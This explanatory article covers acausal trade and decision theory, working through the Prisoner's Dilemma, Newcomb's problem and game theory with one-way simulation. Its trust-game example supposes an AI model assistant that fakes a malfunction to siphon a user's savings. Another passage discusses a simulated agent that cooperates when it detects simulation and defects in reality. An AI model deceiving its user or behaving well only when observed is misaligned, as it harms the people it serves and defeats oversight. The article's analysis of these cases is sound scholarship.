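# Acausal trade between agents of unequal computing power

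## What is acausal trade, and what does it ask of each party?

Acausal trade is cooperation between two parties that cannot communicate or affect each other. Each does something the other values because it predicts that the other will do the same, though neither can ever check whether the other did. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among its options, and in particular from a long debate over whether two isolated players of a one-off game can have good reason to cooperate.

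Accounts of acausal trade usually assume that both parties can predict each other. This is a large assumption, because two distant civilisations might differ enormously in computing power. The stronger one could then perhaps model the weaker in detail, without the weaker being able to do the same. Whether they could still trade depends on what acausal trade requires of each party.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

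The one-off game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players, out of contact, each choose to cooperate or to defect. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use the following payoffs, with the row player's first in each cell:

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the other player cooperates with probability p. Cooperating then yields 2p on average, and defecting yields 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, which is 1 more whatever p is. Yet two players who both reason this way get 1 each, when they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated.

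Suppose the players are two copies of the same deterministic program, and each knows this. They will make the same move, so the only possible outcomes are 2 each and 1 each. Causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they bring about, still recommends defecting, because neither copy's move causes the other's and the calculation above still holds. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by how well things are likely to go given that one takes them. It recommends cooperating, because a copy's own cooperation is excellent evidence that its twin cooperates too.

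The match need not be perfect. Soares and Fallenstein mention an opponent who makes the same move 90% of the time. With the payoffs above, evidential reasoning gives an average of 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting. The two averages are equal when the moves match 75% of the time.

In *Sanity and Survival*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985) had reached the same verdict by thinking about arithmetic. Two schoolchildren at opposite ends of the United States who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. If reasoning settles what to do in the dilemma, it must settle it the same way for everyone who reasons well, so the only remaining question is which shared answer is better. Hofstadter called thinkers *superrational* if they reason this way and count on the rest of the group to do the same.

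Hofstadter also tested superrationality on twenty friends, in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0. Each friend sent in a single move, which counted against all nineteen others. Fourteen defected and six cooperated. The defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15, whereas unanimous cooperation would have paid everyone $57. Some of the cooperators had reasons unrelated to superrationality, including one who didn't want to go on record in an international journal as a defector. Superrational cooperation requires the parties to reach their choices by similar reasoning, which broad similarity between them doesn't guarantee.

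### Newcomb's problem and three answers to it

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, one party predicts what the other will choose. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version with a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor whose past predictions were right 99% of the time has put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the transparent one behind. She has already left when the agent chooses whether to take the opaque box alone or both boxes.

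A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because the second adds $1,000 whether or not the money is in the other. An evidential decision theorist takes one, because people who take one box average $990,000 and people who take two average $11,000.

Updateless decision theory also recommends taking one box, but for a different reason. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have been best to choose before learning its own situation. Before the prediction, the best policy is to take one box, because that policy leads the predictor to fill it. In the dilemma between copies, the same agent reasons that its algorithm determines both moves, so it chooses a payoff of 2 each over 1 each, even if it doesn't care about its copy.

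Evidential and updateless reasoners choose differently in a case that Dai (2009) uses in *Towards a New Decision Theory* to introduce the updateless approach. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. An agent that has just seen heads gains nothing by paying. According to the LessWrong reference page *Updateless Decision Theory*, causal and evidential reasoners both refuse at that point, though both would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. The updateless agent pays, because the policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. Similarly, a party to an acausal trade may well have to hand something over when it already knows, or thinks it knows, what the other side will do.

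Yudkowsky and Soares explain how a choice can be connected to an earlier prediction by comparing the agent and the predictor's model of the agent to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both calculators give the same answer to the same sum, even if their designs differ. They contrast this with an imaginary lesion that makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. Refraining from smoking would be evidence that a person doesn't have the lesion, but it would do nothing to remove it, because the lesion contains no model of anyone's decision. On this view, a correlation alone gives an agent no reason to cooperate. The other party's conduct has to depend on the agent's reasoning, either through a model of it or through a shared way of thinking.

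Many philosophers reject this reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports the causal theorists' reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. They can grant that it would be wise to cultivate a one-boxing disposition in advance and still hold that taking both boxes is the rational act when the time comes. The dispute is ongoing, and *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends the causal answer in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the causal theorists are right, rational agents won't trade acausally, except perhaps those who bound themselves beforehand. Defenders of acausal trade assume the causal theorists are wrong, and the rest of the subject depends on that assumption.

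### Two civilisations that never meet

Richard Ngo, quoted in the explainer *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, imagines two societies. One values individual happiness above everything, and its people are often solitary. The other values meaningful relationships above everything, and its people often suffer for love. The first could make room for relationships while giving up little happiness, and the second could presumably make room for happiness while giving up little in its relationships. If each devoted 10% of its effort to what the other values, both would be better off by their own standards.

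Ngo's leaders meet, and one of them proposes the deal. If the societies were instead so far apart that a ship leaving one at the speed of light would never reach the other, as is probably true of Earth and most of the universe, nobody could propose anything. Each society could only work out that the other may exist, what it would want, and whether it would give its 10%. The payoffs are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each society would most like to receive without giving, but prefers both giving to neither giving. If both give because each predicts that the other will, they have traded acausally.

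In *Acausal trade: Introduction*, Stuart Armstrong simplifies the set-up to agents in separate rooms. Each agent can act only in its own room, can give up some of its own utility to raise another's, and may not be sure that any other agent exists. In *"Fully" acausal trade*, Armstrong (2019) distinguishes a copy in the next room, whom the agent will meet afterwards, from a copy in the next universe, whom it will never meet. Reputation and revenge are entirely irrelevant only in the second case.

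One commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, an informal introduction to the idea, asked why anyone should bother giving if the other side is going to give anyway. The commenter added that, to answer this objection, one side's belief about what the other will do must somehow depend on what the other actually does. A society that would give regardless is making a gift, and its beneficiary owes nothing for it. How well the trade works therefore depends on how accurate the predictions are.

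### How one party can predict another

The most direct way to predict the other party is to run it. *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) remarks that predicting a program is no mystery, since running another copy on the same inputs is enough. A second method is to prove something about the other party without running it. In Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), two programs are in separate rooms, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate.

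The third method is introspection. An agent can infer that a near-copy who differs only in shoe colour will almost certainly decide as it does, but the inference weakens as their reasoning differs more. One of Hofstadter's friends, Scott Buresh, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time. He assumed that he was typical and forecast six or seven cooperators out of twenty, and there were six. An accurate forecast doesn't produce cooperation by itself, however. Buresh defected because he treated his own choice as independent of the others'.

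Predicting the other party by running a model of it becomes difficult when both sides try it. If A runs a model of B while B decides by running a model of A, then A's model of B must contain a model of A, which contains a model of B, and so on. Martin Gardner, another of the twenty friends, complained of "endless regresses" and reluctantly defected. Programs have the same problem. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) notes that an agent can't evaluate an action just by running its model of the world many times, since the world may contain other agents of the same type and the runs may never end.

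Two acausal traders cannot each predict the other by simulating its entire decision process. If A's deliberation includes a complete run of B's, A takes more steps than B to reach a decision. If B's deliberation also includes a complete run of A's, B takes more steps than A, which is a contradiction. This is true regardless of how fast or evenly matched their machines are, so for the traders to predict each other, at least one must use something other than full simulation.

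The regress occurs only when both parties simulate each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) includes a game in which one program outputs a fixed move, while the other simulates it and then responds, so both programs finish. Superrational players also avoid the regress, because they see that their positions are symmetric and decide without nested simulations.

A weaker party may also be unable to do enough computation to predict a stronger one. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, applies the time hierarchy theorem, a result about what programs can do in limited time, to prediction. Take programs that run for n² steps on an input of size n. A general simulator can reproduce any of them in slightly more steps, say n^2.0001, but no general simulator can do it in significantly fewer than n². So a predictor needs only a bit more computing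 power than its target, but one with much less will fall short. A machine that performs a thousandth as many steps per day would need about 1,000 days to replay one day of the larger machine's computing. A patient party could wait, so the limit is the total computation it can do before it has to act.

The theorem applies to simulators that must handle *every* program, but particular programs can be easy to predict. If a program computes for a year and then prints "cooperate" whatever it found, anyone who knows this can predict its output without running it. An agent can therefore lack the computing power to re-run a mind and still know what that mind will do on one question.

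However much computing power a predictor has, it also needs information about its target. Aaronson sets the computational obstacles aside and worries about whether a predictor could gather that information. Another commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* raises the same objection to acausal trade as a whole: superintelligences might model each other well enough if each had a good description of the other, but nobody supplies that description, and there are far too many possible partners to go through. This objection applies to the stronger party too. It is a reason to ask how much detail a trade requires, because the missing description matters less if the trade requires less detail.

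### Computing power and resources

The LessWrong and Alignment Forum reference entry *Acausal trade* gives two conditions for acausal trade. The parties must be smart enough to predict each other's behaviour and act on the prediction. They must also be close enough in power that the weaker party can do something worthwhile for the stronger one, as in ordinary commerce.

It is easy to run these together, since "power" could mean either. The first condition is about computation and the second about resources: matter, energy, territory, whatever a party can turn to someone else's purposes. A civilisation might hold a whole galaxy and own slow computers. A superb computer might sit on one small rock. For any one party, the possibilities are these:

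| | It can offer its partner something worthwhile | It can offer next to nothing |
|---|---|---|
| It can predict its partner | The standard case: both conditions hold | It understands the deal and has nothing to pay with |
| It cannot predict its partner | It could pay, but can't model the party it would be paying | Neither condition holds |

The lower left cell may contain fewer parties than it seems to, because a party rich in matter and energy can build more computers and, given enough time, might move up a row. A party will stay in that cell if it must act before it has built the computers, or if its partner is building them faster.

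That cell rules out trade less clearly than the entry suggests. The entry justifies its first condition on the grounds that if one agent is foolish enough to defect, and the other clever enough to foresee it, neither will cooperate. That is true, but it only covers an agent that defects. An agent with very little ability to predict anyone might still cooperate, and its partner might be able to foresee that it will.

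The chooser in Newcomb's problem is in roughly the weaker party's position, because she has no working model of the predictor. She knows that the predictor is nearly always right and that the million goes to people who take one box, and those facts are enough for her to act on. The problem stipulates these facts, but a civilisation that will never observe its partner would have to learn its facts some other way. Which facts about the stronger party does the weaker one need to know?

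## What happens when only one party can simulate the other?

A party that can run an accurate model of its partner doesn't have to guess what the partner will do. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyzes how this changes games in which only one of two players can simulate the other, and simulating subtracts from that player's payoff. The motivating case is AI agents, since anyone with an agent's source code can run it in advance, but the mathematics applies to players of any kind.

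### The simulation game

The simulation game starts with any game in which two players each choose from a finite list of actions. It gives one player, the simulator, the extra option to give up an amount c of its payoff, learn exactly which action the other player has chosen, and play the best response. The other player can't tell whether it has been simulated, or at least can't change its action if it has.

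Kovařík and colleagues look for Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies such that neither player could do better by changing its own strategy alone. A strategy may involve chance. Suppose the simulated party takes action b with probability q(b), and the simulator gets u(a, b) by answering with action a. The *value of information* of simulating is

VoI = Σ q(b) · max u(a, b) − max Σ q(b) · u(a, b),

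where the sums run over b and each maximum is over a. The first term is what the simulator earns on average if it sees each action before responding. The second is what it earns from the one action that does best against the odds. The difference is zero if the simulator already knows what the other party will do, and also if the same action is best for it in every case.

The simulator should always simulate if the value of information is greater than c, and never if it is less. A simulator that simulates only some of the time must therefore be indifferent, so the value of information must be exactly c. That value depends on the probabilities with which the simulated party chooses its actions, so those probabilities must make it equal c.

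### The trust game

The main example has Alice deciding whether to let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her savings of $100k. If Bobble cooperates, the arrangement makes a profit of $50k, which they split. But Bobble may have instructed the assistant to fake a malfunction and siphon off the whole $150k. Alice can trust Bobble, walk out, or pay a programmer $7k to simulate the assistant and then trust it only if it is going to cooperate. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first:

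| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the bottom row, there is no deal. If Bobble defects with probability d, Alice earns an average of 25(1 − d) − 100d = 25 − 125d by trusting it, which is positive only if d is below 20%. But if Alice were going to trust Bobble, it would defect, because it would get 150 instead of 25. So Alice walks out, and both get nothing.

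With the bottom row, it isn't stable for Alice to always simulate and Bobble to always cooperate. If Bobble always cooperated, Alice could save $7k by trusting it without simulating it, and if she always did that, Bobble would defect. In the equilibrium that allows a deal, both of them randomize.

Alice must be indifferent between trusting Bobble blindly and simulating. If Bobble defects with probability d, trusting blindly earns her 25 − 125d, and simulating earns her 25(1 − d) − 7 = 18 − 25d. These are equal when d = 0.07, so Bobble defects 7% of the time.

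Bobble must also be indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Cooperating earns it 25 whether or not Alice simulates it, while defecting earns it 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. If she simulates with probability s, defecting earns an average of 150(1 − s), which equals 25 when 1 − s = 1/6. So Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly with probability 1/6.

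Compared with walking out, Alice then gains an average of 25 − 125 × 0.07 = 16.25 thousand dollars, and Bobble gains 25 thousand. If Alice could look for free, she would average 0.93 × 25 = 23.25 thousand, which is 7 thousand more than she gets from trusting blindly, as expected. Bobble robs her only when it defects and she hasn't looked, which happens about 1.2% of the time.

If simulation costs c thousand dollars, for any c up to 20, the same calculation gives d = c/100 and an average of 25 − 1.25c for Alice. Her probability of simulating stays at 5/6, but Bobble defects less often when simulation is cheaper. Alice gets the whole benefit, since Bobble gets 25 regardless. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, in general, changing c between a finite number of breakpoints doesn't affect the simulator's strategy and changes the simulated party's strategy linearly.

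Simulation makes the deal possible, but the parties still have to expect it of each other, because the old outcome is still an equilibrium. If Alice expects Bobble to defect at least 72% of the time, simulating earns her at most 25 × 0.28 − 7 = 0, so she may as well walk out without simulating. Bobble then gets nothing whatever it does, so it has no reason to defect less.

### The simulated party as leader

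Suppose somebody subsidises simulation, so that its cost c is negative. The simulator then always runs the simulation, and the simulated party knows that the simulator will best-respond to whatever it chooses. The simulated party should therefore pick the action that gives it the highest payoff after that response. Bobble gets 25 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it cooperates.

Economists call a player a *Stackelberg leader* if it chooses first and the other player sees that choice before responding. Kovařík and colleagues prove that subsidised simulation always makes the simulated party the leader. Free simulation does nearly the same, but it also allows some equilibria in which the simulator doesn't always simulate. The weaker party leads because the simulator can use its extra knowledge only to respond. If that response is predictable, the weaker party can take it into account when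 choosing.

Leading is often an advantage. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, proved that a leader who can commit to probabilities for its actions does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the simultaneous-move game. Bobble can't rely on that guarantee because Alice learns its exact action, not just the probabilities. A party that needs to be unpredictable, as in a guessing game, does badly when the other side knows its move in advance.

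A further difficulty arises if looking has even a small cost. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) explains that a follower who is already certain what the leader has done learns nothing by looking, so the follower won't look. The leader foresees this and acts as if the moves were simultaneous. The paper describes the economist Felix Várdy's 2004 result that, however small the cost, the leader's advantage vanishes in every equilibrium without randomness, but survives in an equilibrium with randomness if the cost is low enough. The trust game fits this description, since Bobble's 7% chance of defecting gives Alice a reason to look.

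Randomness doesn't always preserve the leader's advantage. Morgan and Várdy show in *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) that a small cost of observation eliminates it in many standard games, including the textbook one in which firms choose how much to produce. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer attribute this to the continuous range of actions in those games, which under certain conditions leaves no equilibrium with randomness. A gift to a distant civilisation could also be of any size, so this result may apply to acausal trade better than the result from the two-action trust game.

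Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer nevertheless doubt that the leader's advantage disappears in practice. A real follower is never quite certain of the leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs, and even a little doubt gives observing the leader's move some value. They cite laboratory experiments in which leaders kept their advantage when observation was cheap and lost it when observation was expensive. A civilisation that has never observed its partner would surely have more than a little doubt, so the partner probably wouldn't need to defect occasionally to be worth simulating.

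### Where simulation helps and where it hurts

The trust game belongs to a wider class that Kovařík and colleagues call *generalised trust games*. In these, if the simulated party could commit to an action first, the outcome would be better for both parties than any equilibrium of the original game. The only thing standing in the way of cooperation is that the simulator can't trust the simulated party. Their Theorem 5 states that if simulation is cheap enough, such a game has an equilibrium in which the simulator sometimes simulates and both parties do better than in any equilibrium without simulation. (The theorem also requires that if the simulator has several equally good responses to an action, the simulated party doesn't care which one it picks.)

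No comparably simple rule covers games in general. Deciding whether simulation helps both sides is co-NP-hard, so there is very probably no efficient method that works for every game. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the simulated party can only lose from being simulated. In some other games, the simulator would be better off without the ability to simulate. In still others, both parties do best when simulation uses some of the simulator's resources, but not so many that it is never worthwhile, because never simulating would be unfair to one party and always simulating would be unfair to the other.

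Simulation can also harm both parties. Suppose one party proposes a joint business that would earn each of them 100. The second party will keep its profit in an account with a four-letter password. If the first guesses the password, it can steal the money, ending with 200 and leaving the second with −10. But a wrong guess means jail, with a payoff of −999, and there are 456,976 possible passwords. Without simulation, the first wouldn't risk a guess, so the business goes ahead. If the first could simulate the second, it could learn the password and steal the money. The second would therefore refuse the deal, and neither would earn the 100.

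If the first party can simulate the second for less than 100, however, it can learn the password, and stealing becomes its best response. The second party foresees this and refuses the proposal, so both lose 100 because the first party can simulate the second. Even if the first party wants to leave the account alone, it cannot show that it will.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the trust game, only Bobble can betray the other player. Once Alice knows that Bobble will cooperate, her best move is to trust it, so Bobble can rely on her to do so.

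Suppose Bobble could simulate Alice instead. If it found that she was going to trust it, its best response would be to take the $150k. Alice can work this out without simulating anybody, so she walks out, as she did when neither of them could simulate. Simulating Alice removes Bobble's uncertainty about her, but not its incentive to take the money if she trusts it.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs from the previous section, defecting always yields 1 more than cooperating, so a best-responding simulator defects whatever it predicts the other party will do. The simulated party then gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it defects too. Both get 1, the same as they would without simulation.

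In the prisoner's dilemma, reducing the computation that simulation requires doesn't help the parties cooperate. The simulator would act the same way whatever it learned, so the value of information is zero. The simulated party is the Stackelberg leader, but this doesn't help either because, as Babajanyan, Melkikh and Allahverdyan (2019) point out in *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game*, the follower answers every move with defection. The dilemma isn't a generalised trust game, and Theorem 5 doesn't apply to it.

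Acausal trade has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, so each party needs a reason to trust the other. With one-way simulation, the stronger party can find out whether the weaker one will give. The weaker party knows this, but still needs a reason to expect the stronger one to give anything in return.

Being able to simulate the other party doesn't help much with trade if the simulator is an evidential reasoner. Unlike a near-copy, it has effectively seen the other's move, so its own choice gives it no further evidence about that move. It is in the same position as the agent in counterfactual mugging who is asked for $100 after the coin has landed heads. An updateless simulator might still cooperate if that was the best policy to adopt before running the simulation.

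### What conditional cooperation would change

The assumption behind all this is that the simulator best-responds to whatever it learns.

 

Suppose the simulator instead cooperates if and only if its model of the weaker party does. The weaker party now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) makes the general point that a conditional commitment by just one player solves the Prisoner's Dilemma. Better understanding or communication won't help the players, because they already know everything about the game.

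The weaker party can have reason to cooperate even if it is unsure that the stronger one has such a policy. Suppose it thinks there is a probability r that the stronger party cooperates conditionally, and that otherwise the stronger party always defects. Cooperating is then worth 2r on average and defecting is worth 1, so the weaker party should cooperate if r is more than one half.

If the weaker party loses k by giving and gains b by receiving, it should give when r is greater than k/b. For example, if it would gain ten times as much from the stronger party's help as it loses by helping, r needs to be only a little over 10%. This is a much weaker requirement than being able to simulate the stronger party, though a weaker party with no evidence about the stronger one may struggle to justify an estimate of even 10%.

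The stronger party's model doesn't have to be perfect either. If it predicts the weaker party's move correctly with probability a, whether that move is to cooperate or defect, the weaker party earns 2a by cooperating and 3(1 − a) + a = 3 − 2a by defecting. Cooperating is better if a is above 75%, the same threshold as for two near-copies whose moves usually match.

A conditional cooperator may, however, take most of the gains from cooperation. Babajanyan and colleagues study a second mover who promises to defect if the first mover defects, and to cooperate with some probability q if the first mover cooperates. With the payoffs used here, the first mover gets 2q by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it will cooperate even if q is only slightly more than one half. The second mover then gets 2q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − q, which is almost 2.5, while the first mover gets barely more than 1. Their total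 is about 3.5, compared with 4 under full cooperation.

So even a reliable promise to reciprocate may be worth very little to the weaker party. One advantage of the stingy promise is that the second mover gains less by breaking it. Breaking a promise of full cooperation raises its payoff from 2 to 3, but breaking the stingy one raises it only from about 2.5 to 3 on average. Babajanyan and colleagues suggest that repeated play or a loss of prestige could deter the second mover from breaking its promise, but neither is available between parties who will never meet and can never check what the other did.

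Newcomb's problem and *Parfit's hitchhiker* both avoid this difficulty by stipulation. In the latter, a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him once they reach town. Kovařík and colleagues observe that both problems resemble the trust game with simulation, except that the predictor's behaviour is fixed in advance. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the predictor cannot predict that the player will take one box and still withhold the million.

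### When the simulator learns only the odds

A simulator can learn the other party's exact action only if it can predict any randomness that party uses to choose. This is a strong assumption, because the simulated party might have a physical source of randomness that nobody can predict. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and considers a simulator that learns only the probability of each action. Against an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors at random, the first kind of simulator wins every time, while the second learns only that each move has a probability of one third.

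The benefit in the trust game then disappears. In the new version, Alice considers lending money to Bob, who acts through a robot. If she trusts the robot and it cooperates, each gains $20k; if it defects, she loses $100k and Bob gains $100k. Simulating the robot costs her $2k.

Suppose Bob was going to submit a robot that always cooperates. He could replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, and Alice, having simulated it, would still trust it. She will trust any robot whose probability of cooperating, p, satisfies 20p − 100(1 − p) ≥ 0, or p ≥ 83.3%. She would need p ≥ 85% to recover the $2k she paid for the simulation, but that money is already spent when she decides whether to trust the robot, so it doesn't affect her decision. Bob therefore lowers p to 83.3%. Trusting the robot then earns Alice nothing on average, so she has no reason to pay for a simulation, and the only equilibrium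 left is the one in which she walks out.

When Alice could see the exact action, Bobble couldn't mix in defections this way, because she would catch each one she looked for. Against a robot that defects at random, she can only decide whether the odds are good enough, and Bob sets them to be *just* good enough. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation never creates an equilibrium that is better for both in games where the simulated party sees the simulator's choice before acting (assuming the simulated party never picks a response when another would be better for both). The simple trust game is equivalent to such a game.

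The benefit remains if Alice can trust the robot partially and it can't tell partial trust from full trust. Suppose partial trust gives each of them $10k if the robot cooperates, and costs her $25k, to Bob's benefit, if it defects. If the robot cooperates with probability p, she chooses full trust when 120p − 100 is at least 35p − 25 (in thousands of dollars), or p ≥ 75/85, about 88.2%. Bob doesn't want p to be lower, because Alice would switch to partial trust and he would lose more than he gained. Alice now expects to earn about $5.9k from trusting the robot, some of which she can use to pay for the simulation.

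In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually submits the 88.2% robot but occasionally submits one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates and otherwise trusts partially without simulating. Simulating saves her $25k when the robot always defects, so she is indifferent between simulating and not if Bob submits that robot 2/25 = 8% of the time. Bob is indifferent between the two robots if Alice simulates with probability 9/29, or about 31%. Alice then averages about $3.4k and Bob about $17.2k, whereas both get nothing if she walks out.

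A smaller stake helps Alice only if it also improves her ratio of gain to risk. Full trust offers her a gain of 20 for a risk of 100, while partial trust offers 10 for a risk of 25. If partial trust instead halved both numbers, so that she risked 50 to gain 10, the ratio would be the same as under full trust and Bob could again push her gain down to zero. A stronger civilisation could presumably vary the size of its gift, but this would help it only if the smaller exchanges had a better ratio.

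The 2024 paper identifies two further cases in which both sides can benefit when the simulator learns only the odds of the other party's actions. In the first, the parties must settle on the same deal before the question of trust arises, they prefer different deals, and the simulated party loses heavily if the simulator withdraws late. In the second, cooperation requires privacy. If the simulated party chooses its password at random, the simulator learns only that every password is equally likely, and the deal can go ahead. Exact simulation would reveal the password and prevent the deal.

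Unpredictable randomness is less of a problem for a conditional cooperator than for a best-responder. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma the simulator learns that the weaker party will cooperate with probability p, and then cooperates with the same probability. The weaker party's average payoff is 1 + p, so it does best by always cooperating. Bob can gain by cooperating less often because Alice accepts anything that leaves her no worse off. He would have no reason to do this with a simulator that matched his probability of cooperating.

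### Parties who never meet

Bobble wants Alice to simulate its assistant, so it gives her the source code. Distant civilisations can't do this for each other. The simulator would have to reconstruct its partner from what it knows about physics, evolution and the kinds of society that tend to arise, and neither paper discusses how accurate the result would be. Kovařík and colleagues worry that a party might share fake code, or change the code after sharing it. A party that sends nothing can't cheat in that way, but the simulator may model a civilisation that doesn't exist.

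Both papers also assume that the players know what game they are in. Bobble is willing to cooperate because it expects Alice to simulate five times out of six. If it expected her to simulate less often, it would always defect. The weaker of two distant parties has to form this expectation without hearing from the stronger one. It has to judge whether the stronger party exists, whether that party can and will run the simulation, and which actions that party would count as cooperating. Even if both parties get all of this right, the game may still have an equilibrium in which they make no deal, alongside the better one.

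The simulated party must also be unable to tell a simulation from reality. Otherwise, it would cooperate in the simulation and defect in reality. Kovařík and colleagues expect this ability to become harder to rule out as situations grow more complicated and the simulated agents more capable. The requirement might be easier to meet in acausal trade, because the parties never make contact, so the simulated party can't use contact as a sign that it is in reality. But a simulated civilisation could inspect its whole surroundings for mistakes, and a simulation good enough to withstand that might take more resources than the trade is worth.

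The most serious omission is the case where the simulator doesn't simply play a best response. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a best response limits how widely their results apply, and they leave other policies for future work. If the stronger party does play a best response, the weaker one should keep its 10%. If the stronger party cooperates conditionally, the weaker one needs some reason to think so. Because it can't simulate the stronger party, that reason would have to come from something less than a simulation, such as a proof about how the stronger party decides.

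## Can being weaker or more predictable be an advantage?

A party that can't simulate its partner may still know how the partner acts on its predictions, and that is sometimes enough for the weaker party to do better than the stronger one. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a game they credit to Vladimir Slepnev (2011). A human and a computer agent that can fully simulate her each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise both get nothing.

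The human can't run the agent, but she has heard that it predicts people very well, so she writes 9. The agent simulates her and sees that she will write 9. Any number except 1 would then earn it nothing, so it writes 1. The human gets $9 and the agent gets $1, even though the agent knew exactly what she would do and she knew only one general fact about it.

If neither player could simulate the other, any pair of numbers adding up to exactly 10 would be an equilibrium, including 5 and 5. When only the agent can simulate, the human is in effect the Stackelberg leader and can pick the equilibrium she likes best. She stops at 9 because if she wrote 10, the agent would get nothing no matter what it wrote, so it would have no reason to keep its own number low.

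Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent. This is especially awkward because their agent follows a version of updateless decision theory, which is meant to stop an agent from losing out because of what it observes. But the agent calculates the 9 instead of observing it. Under this version of the theory, the agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I choose this, I will get that", starting with the best outcomes, and acts on the first one it finds. The agent can prove that the human writes 9, so it never considers what she would have written if it had been a different sort of agent.

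A natural reply is that the agent should be the kind that always writes 5. If the human knows this, she will write 5 too, since anything higher would earn her nothing.

Her best reply depends on how likely she thinks it is that the agent always writes 5. Call that probability s, and suppose that otherwise the agent gives in to whatever she writes. Writing 5 earns her $5 either way, while writing 9 earns her $9(1 − s) on average, so she should write 5 only if s is above 4/9, or about 44%. If s is lower, she writes 9, and she and the agent both get nothing if it does always write 5.

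Stubbornness helps the agent only if it changes what the human writes. Suppose she always writes 9 to agents that give in, so that giving in earns $1. Always writing 5 earns $5 if she writes 5 and nothing if she writes 9, so it is better than giving in if she writes 5 to stubborn agents more than a fifth of the time. She therefore doesn't have to be good at recognising them. But if she writes 9 to all powerful predictors, a stubborn agent loses the dollar it would have earned by giving in. In a one-off game against a stranger, the agent has no reputation to help her tell whether it is stubborn.

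### Agent simulates predictor

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has more computing power than the agent whose choice it predicts. *Agent simulates predictor* is a version in which the agent has more.

The predictor can't run the agent, but it knows how the agent is built and can reason about it in general terms. After a short calculation, the predictor either puts $1 million in the opaque box or leaves it empty. The agent knows how the predictor works, so it repeats the calculation and learns what is in the box. It treats the contents as settled, and because taking both boxes earns $1,000 more either way, it takes both.

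Because the agent takes both boxes whatever its calculation shows, the predictor can foresee its choice without running the agent. The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. An evidential or updateless agent with too little computing power to repeat the predictor's calculation would have known only that the predictor is usually right, so it would have taken one box and received the million.

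A similar problem arises in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is closer to acausal trade. Suppose the weaker party will cooperate if and only if it concludes that the stronger one will. The stronger party works out what the weaker one has concluded, treats it as fixed, and defects, since it gets 1 more by defecting whatever the weaker party does. The weaker party foresees this by the same short argument and defects too. Each gets 1 instead of the 2 it would get if both cooperated. The weaker party gains nothing from being weaker, and the stronger party's extra computing power harms both.

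A formal version of agent simulates predictor, in which each side reasons by searching for proofs, shows that computing power isn't the only thing that matters. One side searches through far more proofs, which represents greater computing power, but it has weaker axioms. It uses Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of whole numbers. The other side uses ZFC, the standard theory of sets, which can prove that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true.

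Suppose first that the agent has more computing power and the predictor has stronger axioms. The predictor searches all ZFC proofs up to some length N, and fills the box if it finds a proof that the agent will take only that box. The agent searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic. It looks first for a proof that one of its actions pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing, and takes the first action for which it finds such a proof.

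The predictor's search is finite, so Peano arithmetic can trace it step by step and prove what is in the box. If the box is full, the agent finds a proof that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000. If it is empty, the best proof the agent can find is that taking both pays $1,000. The agent takes both in each case. The predictor can prove this quickly from its stronger axioms, without retracing the agent's enormous search, so it leaves the box empty.

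Now suppose that the predictor has more computing power and the agent has stronger axioms. The agent searches only ZFC proofs up to length N, so it can't retrace what the predictor does. But it has a short proof that the predictor will prove "the agent takes one box" if and only if the agent does take one box. From this it can prove that taking one box pays $1,000,000. It finds no proof of a higher payoff, so it takes one box, and the predictor fills that box.

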